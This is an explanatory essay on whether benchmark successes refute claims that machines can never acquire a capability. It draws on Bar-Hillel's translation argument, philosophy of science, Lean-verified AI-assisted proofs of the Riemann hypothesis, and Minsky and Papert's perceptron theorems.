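# Does passing a benchmark refute the claim that a capability gap can never be closed?

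## What is being claimed when someone says a machine will never do something?

An impossibility claim about artificial intelligence is a statement that no machine, or no machine of a stated kind, will ever acquire a particular capability. Linguists, philosophers and computer scientists have made such claims since the early decades of digital computing. The author usually gives a reason, or barrier, such as a lack of some kind of data or a proof that no procedure exists. If a system later passes a test that the claim seemed to rule out, whether the claim is refuted depends on exactly what the author asserted. Authors often state this only partly.

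An early example comes from machine translation. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who organised the field's first conference in 1952, came to believe that computers would not translate as well as people without human help. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) based his argument on the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a short passage about a boy who finds his lost toy box. A reader of English takes "pen" to mean a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. He claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to make that choice.

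In *You, human*, the translator Michael Farrell (2024) asked three systems to translate the passage into Italian. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 chose the word for a writing pen. Google Translate and DeepL both chose "recinto", an enclosure such as a sheep pen. Farrell concluded that Bar-Hillel had not been wrong. He argued that the passage is ambiguous even for a human translator, because the boy might live on a farm. All three systems also failed on a sentence Farrell wrote about a film that Italians know as "Brian di Nazareth" and English speakers as *Monty Python's Life of Brian*.

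Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation*, read the progress of translation systems the opposite way. They considered the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's related argument that translation needs a holistic, distinctively human way of handling information, and concluded that the strong performance of language models puts his critique in question, "at least from a purely behaviourist perspective".

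Farrell's point about the farm is an odd defence, because it makes the passage a poor test without showing that machines must fail it. Bar-Hillel's own defence was better. He allowed from the start that a program might get the sentence right by an arbitrary, ad hoc rule, but added that the next example would expose it. So by his own account, one correct translation could not settle the matter.

### Capabilities, benchmarks and proxies

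A capability is what a system can reliably do under suitable conditions, rather than what it did on one occasion. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) define it more precisely. A model can do X if there is some set of background conditions, such as a way of wording the prompt, under which it reliably succeeds at X whenever it "tries". An output counts as a try at X, with no will or intention implied, when aiming at X explains the output better than any rival explanation does.

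We can find out which explanation is best by changing the input. Suppose a model answers 57 when a user asks for the sum of 23 and 34. If the model is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, and rewording the question should not. A model told beforehand to reply 57 to everything also gives the correct sum, but it still answers 57 after the numbers change. Harding and Sharadin call the adding model's success a capability and the other model's success a coincidence.

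Bar-Hillel supplied a pair of sentences that can provide the same test for "pen": "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen". A program that chooses the writing instrument whenever "inkstand" appears nearby translates the first correctly and the second incorrectly. Farrell reports no such variants, so his two successes don't show how the systems produced them.

Some machine learning researchers define "capability" more broadly. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) treats a question as within a model's capability if the model can generate a correct answer. In practice, the model's chance of success in a single attempt, *p*, must exceed a small threshold, typically between 0.001 and 0.01. The chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt therefore has about an 87% chance of succeeding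 at least once in 100 attempts.

The two usages can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) includes a made-up example with ten tasks and four attempts at each. The model solves nine of the tasks at least once but none of them on all four attempts. Its score is 90% if one success per task is enough and zero if every attempt has to succeed. Which figure matters depends on the use. A mathematician with a quick way to check proofs may need only one good attempt in a hundred, but a hospital could not use an interpreter that succeeded so rarely. Below, "capability" has the stricter sense unless otherwise noted.

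A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, separates the phenomenon of interest from the task and the metric that represent it. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems from school mathematics, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. The word problems are a proxy, a measurable task that stands in for an ability that is harder to measure. A proxy's construct validity is how well it measures the ability it stands in for. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks, so proxies are the norm.

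The toy box sentence is also a proxy for translation ability. Bar-Hillel remarked that choosing a sense for "pen" comes before translation proper, and he admitted he had no idea how often such sentences occur in the documents people want translated. Some abilities may never have a good fixed test. Harding and Sharadin give the example of original scientific or mathematical discovery, where nobody can write down the conditions of success in advance.

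### Competence and performance

A test records performance, which is what a system does on a particular occasion under particular constraints. Most impossibility claims concern competence, the underlying capacity. The distinction comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, illustrate it with a student who passes by cheating and another who knows the material but fails from nerves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to machines, concluding that neither success nor failure on a single test proves whether a system has a capacity.

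Millière and Rathkopf retell a case in which the test conditions determined the result. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen then pointed out that the human participants had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

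Sometimes a model fails because of the form of its input. Language models process text in chunks called tokens, and "strawberry" may reach a model as "str", "aw" and "berry". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that if the model then miscounts the letters, the failure looks more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning.

The distinction can be abused, because an enthusiast can blame any failure on the circumstances. Millière and Rathkopf accept the excuse only if the extra demand lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability in question. If that ability is sensitivity to grammar, asking a model which of two sentences is better English, instead of checking which one it assigns the higher probability, adds a demand that meets both conditions. The excuse is harder to defend in Farrell's test, because knowing what an object is like is part of what Bar-Hillel thought a translator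 needs.

### Mathematical, physical, method-relative and practical claims

People who use the word "never" may have quite different kinds of obstacle in mind.

A mathematical claim holds that no procedure can do the task. The classic example is Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no single procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. A more recent example concerns transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that transformers "cannot solve many sequential reasoning problems in a single forward pass", meaning one run through the network from input to next token. A model that writes out intermediate steps makes many passes, so the limit on one pass does not settle what it can do, and a high score from it does not refute the theorem.

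A physical claim holds that no device can do the task, whatever its program. In *Translation Trouble*, a report on Bar-Hillel's *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (1954), Time wrote that translating real literature would call for "cultural and artistic abilities that cannot be built into a machine", which is worded as a physical claim. Bar-Hillel himself listed what a good translator of novels needs, including imagination and some knowledge of the author's life. Time's sentence is physical only in form, because it doesn't identify a law of nature that keeps these qualities out of machines, in the way that relativity keeps signals from travelling faster than light. A reader can check any such claim by asking which law would make the task impossible.

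A method-relative claim rules out one method and leaves others open. According to a transcript of the Big Technology Podcast, the computer scientist Yann LeCun said that nobody will reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs", that is, by making large language models larger. Success by another kind of system would not refute that claim, but it is hard to tell when a system has become another kind. Developers surround language models with search tools, memory and programs that run the model's code, and Harding and Sharadin suggest treating sufficiently complex additions of this sort as a new model. LeCun's "just" therefore needs to be defined before any result can count against his claim.

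A practical claim is that nobody will get a machine to do the task because it would take too much work. Bar-Hillel warned against assuming that a program that resolves 80% of the ambiguities in a text is most of the way to good translation. He wrote that the remaining 20% would take many times the effort, with a few percent "beyond the reach of every conceivable effort". A technique that takes less work can refute a claim like this without contradicting any principle.

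Bar-Hillel's article makes more than one kind of claim. "No existing or imaginable program" is as strong as a mathematical claim, though he offers no proof. He also says that fully automatic translation of high quality is a dream that will not come true "in the foreseeable future", which is a practical claim with a vague date. Both claims rest on the same barrier. A machine would need to know the relative sizes of pens and boxes, and to handle all such cases it would need a "universal encyclopedia". He thought this hopeless because people know endlessly many facts. For example, anyone who knows that a room holds eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them, and in 1960 nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine do the same.

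A machine can also do what someone claimed it never would without overcoming the barrier they cited. Suppose DeepL chose the enclosure sense of "pen" purely from statistics about which words occur together, with no grasp of size. Bar-Hillel would then have been right that the machine lacked the knowledge but wrong that it needed that knowledge to translate this sentence.

### Scope

To test a claim of "never" against evidence, we need to know which systems and tasks it covers, what counts as success, and over what period. Bar-Hillel (1962) specified most of these in *The Future of Machine Translation*. He claimed that the quality of translation by any fully autonomous system, including translation of scientific and technical texts, "will never approach that of qualified human translators". He set aside machines that learn, calling speculation about their use in translation "premature" at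 best. The systems that Farrell tried had all learned from data. A critic can reply that "never" covers them anyway, and the critic is right on the plain wording.

The standard of success causes as much confusion as the choice of system. *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) notes that some systems had equalled human translators in certain evaluations, but users still quickly ran into errors that badly changed the meaning. In one translated agreement, both parties had the same name, which made the document useless. These systems had met a standard of average quality on selected texts, but not the one Bar-Hillel cared about in 1960, which was that a translation service could do without a human editor.

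"AI will never understand language" has no scope at all as it stands. The table fills it in twice, with invented details.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| System | Any system of any design | A model trained on text alone |
| Task | Decide what an ambiguous word or pronoun refers to in a short passage | Translate contracts and technical reports with no human editor |
| Standard | As accurate as adult readers, on newly written passages | No more meaning-changing errors than a qualified translator makes |
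| Period | Before 2040 | Ever |
| What would refute it | A high score on new passages that differ only in the detail that decides the answer | A checked record of professional work by such a model |

The kind of evidence needed to test Version A began to appear years ago. The Winograd Schema Challenge consists of pairs of almost identical sentences in which common sense determines what a pronoun refers to. *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* reports scores of about 60% for simple techniques with large language models and up to 90%, the human level, for the best systems. Such scores are strong evidence against Version A, provided the sentences were new to the systems. They don't count against Version B, because a model can be excellent at pronouns and still confuse the parties to a contract. A flawless translation record by a system that had also learned from images wouldn't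 count against Version B either, because Version B doesn't cover such systems.

### Claims that no score can reach

Many people who deny that machines understand language would accept neither version, because they are not talking about a level of performance. "The task of prediction is not equivalent to the task of understanding," the computational linguist Allyson Ettinger told Quanta Magazine (2023). *Language Models Model Language* (Borchmann, 2025) adopts the linguist Witold Mańczak's definition of language as everything that people say and write, which makes a model's task mastering the relations among words. Borchmann writes that whether the result is human-like understanding is "irrelevant", just as nobody asks a calculator to understand addition. He and Ettinger could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether understanding matters.

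The best-known claim of this sort is the philosopher John Searle's, that running a program is never enough for understanding. He argued for it in 1980 with a thought experiment called the Chinese Room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, copies out the characters that the rules prescribe, and passes back answers that a native speaker could have written, all without understanding any of it. Searle inferred that a computer running a program doesn't understand either, since it does only what the man does. Critics reply that the whole system of man, rules and records might understand even though the man, who is only one part of it, does not.

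A better score cannot settle this dispute, because Searle grants the machine a perfect score from the outset. Harding and Sharadin make the general point that a purely behavioural test cannot distinguish two capacities that produce the same behaviour in all conditions, and they give "genuine" understanding as a likely example. Looking inside the system can help answer some related questions, such as whether a model that adds correctly has learned a general method or memorised a giant table of sums, a difference that Millière and Rathkopf treat as the mark of real competence. But Searle's argument applies to any program, including one with the best possible method.

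Test results cannot refute Searle's argument, because the man in the room already answers every question correctly. For the same reason, the argument gives no reason to expect a machine to fail at translation, or at any other task that a program could perform. Anyone who predicts that machines will fail needs a different argument.

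## Can one result refute a claim of "never"?

Unlike Searle's argument, a prediction that machines will always fail at some task can turn out to be false. "No system will ever do X" covers every system that anyone will ever build, so a single system that does X makes it false. Failures can't prove it true, because even after a thousand systems have failed at X, the next one may succeed.

The philosopher Karl Popper built his account of science on this asymmetry. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, he observed that one can rewrite a law of nature as a prohibition. For example, the law of conservation of energy becomes "There is no perpetual motion machine". No series of observations can prove such a statement, but a single counterexample, in this case a working perpetual motion machine, would disprove it.

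Two recent events in mathematics illustrate this asymmetry. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859, although it had improved a related result. That failure didn't prove that Claude never would, and in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, announced that he and a version of Claude had proved the hypothesis.

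If the claim is that no system will do X before 2040, and none has by then, the claim is confirmed. Without a deadline, a success could still refute the claim at any time, but years of failure could never confirm it, because a system might succeed later.

Popper thought a theory should be rejected only when a reproducible effect contradicts it, meaning one that other people can produce again by following the same instructions. An isolated report may be a mistake or a fluke. This requirement matters here because "never" has two readings. Someone may mean that no machine will do X even once, which one genuine success would refute. Or they may mean that no machine will ever have X as a capability, which only repeated success on varied cases would refute. Bar-Hillel's remark about ad hoc rules shows that he meant the capability.

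### What a refutation assumes

Even a genuine counterexample refutes a claim only in combination with other beliefs. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that nobody can test a hypothesis in physics by itself. To derive a prediction from it, a physicist has to add assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and the rest of physics. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the physicist can't tell which by logic alone. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), the philosopher W. V. Quine extended this beyond physics and argued that a person can hold on to any statement by changing enough of their other beliefs. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

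Astronomers met the problem twice in the nineteenth century. Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's law of gravity predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the law and dropped the assumption that astronomers knew of all the planets. He calculated where another planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that position. Mercury strayed too, so Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, later named Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit by replacing Newton's law. The same response was logically possible both times, and only later observations showed that it was right for Uranus and wrong for Mercury. The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that such a repair is respectable if it leads to new predictions that come true.

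Suppose a sceptic claims that no machine can do original mathematics, and a machine then passes an exam that the sceptic expected it to fail. The result refutes the claim only if the machine had not seen the answers, nobody helped it, the examiners marked it correctly, and passing the exam requires original mathematics. Some of these assumptions are easy to check. For example, anyone with access to the training data can search it for the exam questions. It is harder to check whether the exam requires originality, because people first have to agree on what originality is.

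### The conclusion and the barrier

Most claims that machines can never do X come with an argument, which usually has two premises. The premises are that machines lack some thing B, the barrier, and that X requires B. If a machine does X, at least one premise must be false, but the success alone doesn't show which. Someone might also supply B before any machine has done X. That argument then fails, but the claim may still be true for some other reason.

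| | Machines still lack B | Machines now have B |
|---|---|---|
| No machine has done X | The claim stands for now | The claim has lost its support but may still be true |
| A machine has done X | The claim is false, and X did not require B | The claim is false, and B may or may not have been necessary |

Bar-Hillel's argument about translation could end up in the top right of the table. If today's language models can supply the everyday facts that he thought no machine could, such as the size of a pen, then his reason for saying that machines will never match a qualified translator no longer holds. But the models might still fall short of one for another reason, such as losing track of who is who in a long contract.

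The bottom left of the table describes a bypass, where a machine does X although the barrier is still there. The best-known bypass in the history of science involves people. In the nineteenth lesson of his *Cours de philosophie positive*, in a volume published in 1835, the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that astronomers could determine the shapes, distances, sizes and movements of the heavenly bodies, but "nous ne saurions jamais étudier par aucun moyen leur composition chimique" (we could never by any means study their chemical composition). English retellings usually say he was writing about stars, but his word, *astres*, also covers planets and moons, and the same sentence rules out knowledge of any living things on their surfaces.

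Comte's barrier was that we can study the stars only by sight. Chemists of his day identified a substance by handling it, which they couldn't do with a star.

When an element is heated until it glows, it gives off light of particular colours, which a prism spreads into a pattern of bright lines. The Sun's spectrum has dark lines instead, and Joseph von Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of them by 1815. In Heidelberg in 1859, two years after Comte died, Gustav Kirchhoff passed sunlight through a flame containing sodium. He expected the sodium's yellow light to fill in two dark lines at the same place in the solar spectrum, but under strong sunlight those lines became darker. He concluded that a vapour absorbs the same colours it emits, and that sodium in the Sun's outer layers caused the two dark lines. He and the chemist Robert Bunsen matched other solar lines to other elements, and by 1864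 William Huggins and William Allen Miller had done the same for bright stars.

The barrier Comte described remained, since light was still the only thing that reached astronomers from the stars. His mistake was to think that light could not carry chemical information. For the Moon, people eventually overcame the barrier itself. The crew of Apollo 11 brought back rocks in 1969, and chemists could then study the Moon's composition by the methods Comte knew.

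A loyal follower of Comte could have used Duhem's point to reject Kirchhoff's result. Kirchhoff had assumed that sodium behaves on the Sun as it does in a flame in Heidelberg, and nobody could go to the Sun to check. But the assumption led to further discoveries. In 1868 astronomers saw a yellow line in sunlight that matched no known element. Norman Lockyer attributed it to a new one, helium, and in 1895 William Ramsay found a gas on Earth that produced the same line. The follower would then have had to explain how a mistaken method had identified a real gas.

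When an AI system passes a test by bypassing an ability it was said to lack, both sides of the argument often feel vindicated. Chess programs beat the best players largely by searching vast numbers of positions. A sceptic could correctly say that they still lacked human judgement, and an enthusiast that they had won anyway. The sceptic was wrong only if he had also said that a machine without such judgement could not win.

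### Mathematics tests and open problems

People doubted whether machines could do original work before computers existed. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned calculating machine, the Analytical Engine, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything", but could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Applied to mathematics, her remark suggests that a machine might carry out a calculation a mathematician had planned, but would not find a proof that nobody knew how to find.

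One way to test a claim of "never" is to give machines very hard problems. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a benchmark maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. It consists of research-level problems by professional mathematicians, and a program marks the answers. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra then solved the one problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between the best systems.

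The two scores come from slightly different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, after finding errors that affected 42% of the problems across FrontierMath. But the errors can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 answers had been wrong, a perfect solver would have scored 58%, and the best system in 2025 scored about 5%.

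FrontierMath is still a proxy for original mathematics. The person who wrote each problem had to know the answer already so that a program could mark it. A sceptic can therefore accept the score of 97.6% and maintain that machines only find what people have found before. A critic who infers from the score that machines can do original work has to assume that solving hard problems with known answers takes the same abilities as solving problems nobody has solved. That may well be true, but the score doesn't establish it.

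Testing a system on an open problem doesn't require this assumption. Nobody has the solution, so a system that finds one can't have copied it and has directly demonstrated the disputed ability. Someone must still confirm that the solution is correct and solves the stated problem. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven famous open problems, the Millennium Prize Problems, and offered $1 million for each. Until 2026, mathematicians had solved only one.

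OpenAI claimed another in September 2026. It concerns whether a smooth flow can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed in a finite time, under the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use to model liquids and gases. The Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI's agents resolved a "forced" version, in which something outside the fluid pushes on it. The mathematician Charles Fefferman's official description of the prize problem allows a smooth outside force in a proof of breakdown. In late November, according to an AFP report in Gulf News, mathematicians thought the proof appeared correct but had not finished vetting it.

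On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a paper claiming a stronger result, breakdown with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* noted that the proof depended on a numerical certificate the two had not yet released.

A correct proof can fail to be an instance of X, as a dispute over another prize problem shows. In October OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, a part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists, and described this as part of the corresponding prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on his blog, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects that the problem's official description specifically excludes the weak kind of existence that OpenAI proved, unless the solver also establishes further properties of the theory.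 His objection does not depend on a mistake in the proof.

### The Riemann hypothesis and Lean

For *s* greater than 1, the Riemann zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …, which has a finite value. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that every other zero has a real part of exactly ½. The positions of the zeros determine how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from a smooth estimate, and number theorists have proved many results that assume Riemann was right.

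Claimed proofs are common. In 2018 Michael Atiyah, who had won the two most prestigious awards in mathematics, presented a five-page paper claiming a proof. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in Gizmodo's *Mathematicians Skeptical of Supposed Million-Dollar Proof*, called the proof "incorrect, or at best far from complete". Experts could judge it quickly because they could read the paper.

Nobody can read Alpöge's proof in that way. On 20 November 2026 he posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. He wrote that a version in ordinary mathematical prose would take more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later admitted this number was a joke and the true length was about 60,000 pages.

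In Lean, an author writes a precise statement and then a proof of it. A small program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow, whether a person or a language model wrote it. So a model can propose any number of bad arguments without making the final result less reliable.

The kernel does not check whether the formal statement means what people take it to mean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard wrote it as two lines of Lean that look right but are false, because Lean counts 0 among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement.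 A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. The zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 1, so if someone mistakenly restricted the Riemann hypothesis to that region, the statement would be true simply because there are no zeros there, and Lean would accept a short proof of it.

OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard counted about 38 cases where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper's main result is a claimed resolution of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily think the code proved the main result.

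Buzzard posted his advice eight days before Alpöge's announcement. He recommended asking four questions, which Torres (2026) lists in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*: whether the Lean version of the theorem means the same as the ordinary one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the advertised theorem, and whether the proof exploits a bug in the kernel. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities from the day after the announcement, answers all four.

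The match between the two statements was unusually easy to confirm. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already described a formal version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. In words, if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of *s* is ½. (The function is undefined at 1, so Lean has to assign it a value there.) Experts had examined this wording well before there was a proof, so Alpöge could not have chosen a version to suit the proof. Confirming the match is much harder for other theorems. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another prize problem, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib.

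Dozens of people compiled the code successfully, and two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem was the one in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. That reduces the risk of a bug. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a fault in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. Buzzard notes that Lean has had a bug of this kind. Two of the checkers also come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

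Michael Rubinstein checked the proof separately at the University of Waterloo (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). An added axiom can hide a gap in a Lean proof, so he listed every axiom that the main theorems depend on and found only Lean's three standard ones. His check also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Eisenstadt and Metz (*Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*) that he had verified the code himself and had seen at least three other verifications.

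As of early December 2026, the evidence that the Riemann hypothesis is true is about as good as software can provide, but no mathematician fully understands why. With the help of three AI systems, Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide that reduces the proof to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, none of which it proves outright. The Clay Institute normally requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal followed by two years of scrutiny. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era". The institute has not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

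### Which claims the proof refutes

Lean can check a theorem's proof, but not who thought of it. A claim about what machines can do also depends on how Alpöge and Claude divided the work, and most of the evidence for that comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude. He says he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method depends on a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a series of mathematical transformations. He credits Claude with determining how many transformations the proof needed and with other crucial steps.

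The account is more believable because Alpöge admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense". If he can't explain those steps, he probably didn't invent them. Nobody has suggested that another mathematician contributed without credit, though it is possible.

If the account is right, the proof refutes the claim that no machine will ever supply a decisive step in solving a major open problem. It also refutes Lovelace's remark, if we extend the remark to all machines, since nobody knew how to order Claude to perform those steps. Her defenders could reply that people built Claude, trained it and told it what to prove. But by that reasoning, a human student whose teacher trained them and set the problem would be unoriginal too.

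Some people argue that language models face a barrier because they only recombine what is in their training data. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. A sceptic might take this to mean that Claude recombined existing ideas on an enormous scale. If so, the barrier remains, but Claude got around it, as Kirchhoff got around Comte's, because recombination was enough for the proof. If Claude did more than recombine, the barrier is gone. Either way, the claim that such a system could never help to prove something new and important is false.

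The result does not refute the claim that no machine will solve such a problem unaided, because Alpöge chose the approach and worked with Claude for months. In a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". OpenAI's October papers are better evidence on this question, because most of the results Quanta Magazine examined came from a single prompt. But the papers address less famous problems, and mathematicians have not yet checked many of them as carefully.

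Choosing what to work on is also a separate matter. Riemann posed the problem, generations of mathematicians decided that it was important, and Alpöge decided to try it. The August result comes closest to a counterexample. Anthropic had asked Claude to prove the hypothesis, and Claude instead improved a different result and offered to write it up as a paper. That took some judgement about what is worth publishing, but posing a question that occupies mathematicians for 167 years takes far more.

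Another claim, that machines will never create a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas, is undecided because nobody has read the proof properly. The mathematician Terence Tao said in a March interview, quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need one or the other. The claim is wrong if Claude created either, but it survives if the 17 million lines turn out to contain a long and ingenious application of known methods.

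One counterexample refutes a claim of "never", however many failures AI developers keep quiet about. Developers might still try many famous problems and announce only the ones that happen to suit their systems. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, argues that this worry no longer applies, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign decades in advance. How developers picked the problem matters when we infer from success on it that a system will succeed on others. Understanding AI raises the possibility that systems which can prove the hardest theorems will still struggle to plan a wedding.

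## What do proofs and in-principle arguments rule out?

Some people support a claim of "never" with a proof, or with an argument that closing the gap is impossible in principle. A correct proof applies to every machine that satisfies its premises. If a machine does what the proof seems to rule out, it must fail to satisfy at least one premise, perhaps because it has an extra part, more time or another kind of data. So we have to check the premises to see which real systems a proof covers.

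### Perceptrons and exclusive-or

The perceptron is an early kind of neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. Minsky and Papert gave it a precise mathematical definition in *Perceptrons* (1969). A perceptron answers a set of simple yes-or-no questions about a picture, scoring each yes as 1 and each no as 0. It multiplies each score by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is greater than a threshold. Training adjusts the weights and the threshold.

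In the simplest perceptron, each question asks only whether one particular point is black. With two points, *x*₁ and *x*₂, the machine is a single threshold unit that outputs 1 when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ > *θ*. Exclusive-or is the function that equals 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. To compute it, the unit would have to satisfy four inequalities:

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Correct output | What the unit needs |
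|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ *θ* |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | *w*₁ > *θ* |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | *w*₂ > *θ* |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *θ* |

Adding the two middle rows gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*θ*. The top row means *θ* is not negative, so 2*θ* is at least *θ*, and *w*₁ + *w*₂ must be greater than *θ*. But the bottom row requires that *w*₁ + *w*₂ not be greater than *θ*. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so no training method can find any.

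Adding a layer lets the network compute exclusive-or. Let unit A output 1 when *x*₁ + *x*₂ > 0.5, and let unit B output 1 when *x*₁ + *x*₂ > 1.5. A is on if at least one input is 1, and B is on only if both are. A third unit outputs 1 when A − B > 0.5, which happens when A is on and B is off, meaning exactly one input is 1.

This network still counts as a perceptron by Minsky and Papert's definition. B checks whether both points are black, which is a question about two points instead of one. Minsky and Papert saw that a perceptron with no limits on its questions could compute anything, because one of the questions could be the whole problem. Their theorems therefore concern perceptrons with restricted questions.

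One of these theorems shows that a perceptron cannot determine whether a figure is all in one piece if its questions each cover only a small patch of the picture. A figure made of three long parallel lines shows why. At each end, a short stroke joins the middle line to either the top or the bottom one. If both strokes go the same way, the line on the other side is left separate. The figure is in one piece only when one stroke goes up and the other goes down, so the correct answer is the exclusive-or of the two ends.

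Let *S* be the perceptron's total when both strokes go up. No question depends on both ends, so turning the left stroke down changes the total by the same amount, *a*, whichever way the right stroke goes. Likewise, turning the right stroke down changes it by *b*. The perceptron classifies the first three figures correctly only if *S* ≤ *θ*, *S* + *a* > *θ* and *S* + *b* > *θ*. The first two inequalities make *a* positive, so by the third, *S* + *a* + *b* is also greater than *θ*, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the fourth figure as being in one piece.

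Allowing larger questions removes the impossibility, but Minsky and Papert showed that on a grid of 100 by 100 squares, some of the questions would have to cover many hundreds of points each. Other properties that seem just as hard are easy to check. For example, a perceptron can check that a figure has no dents or holes with questions about only three points at a time.

### The conjecture about more layers

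Near the end of the book, Minsky and Papert discussed machines with several layers of adjustable weights, but they had no theorem about them. They offered an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem.

They had some reason for pessimism. Perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons. Minsky and Papert reported that the machines usually did well on very simple problems but got much worse as the problems became harder. Nobody had a good general way to train the inner layers. Rosenblatt's rule adjusts a unit's weights by comparing its output with the correct answer, but a unit in an inner layer, such as A or B above, has no correct answer to compare with.

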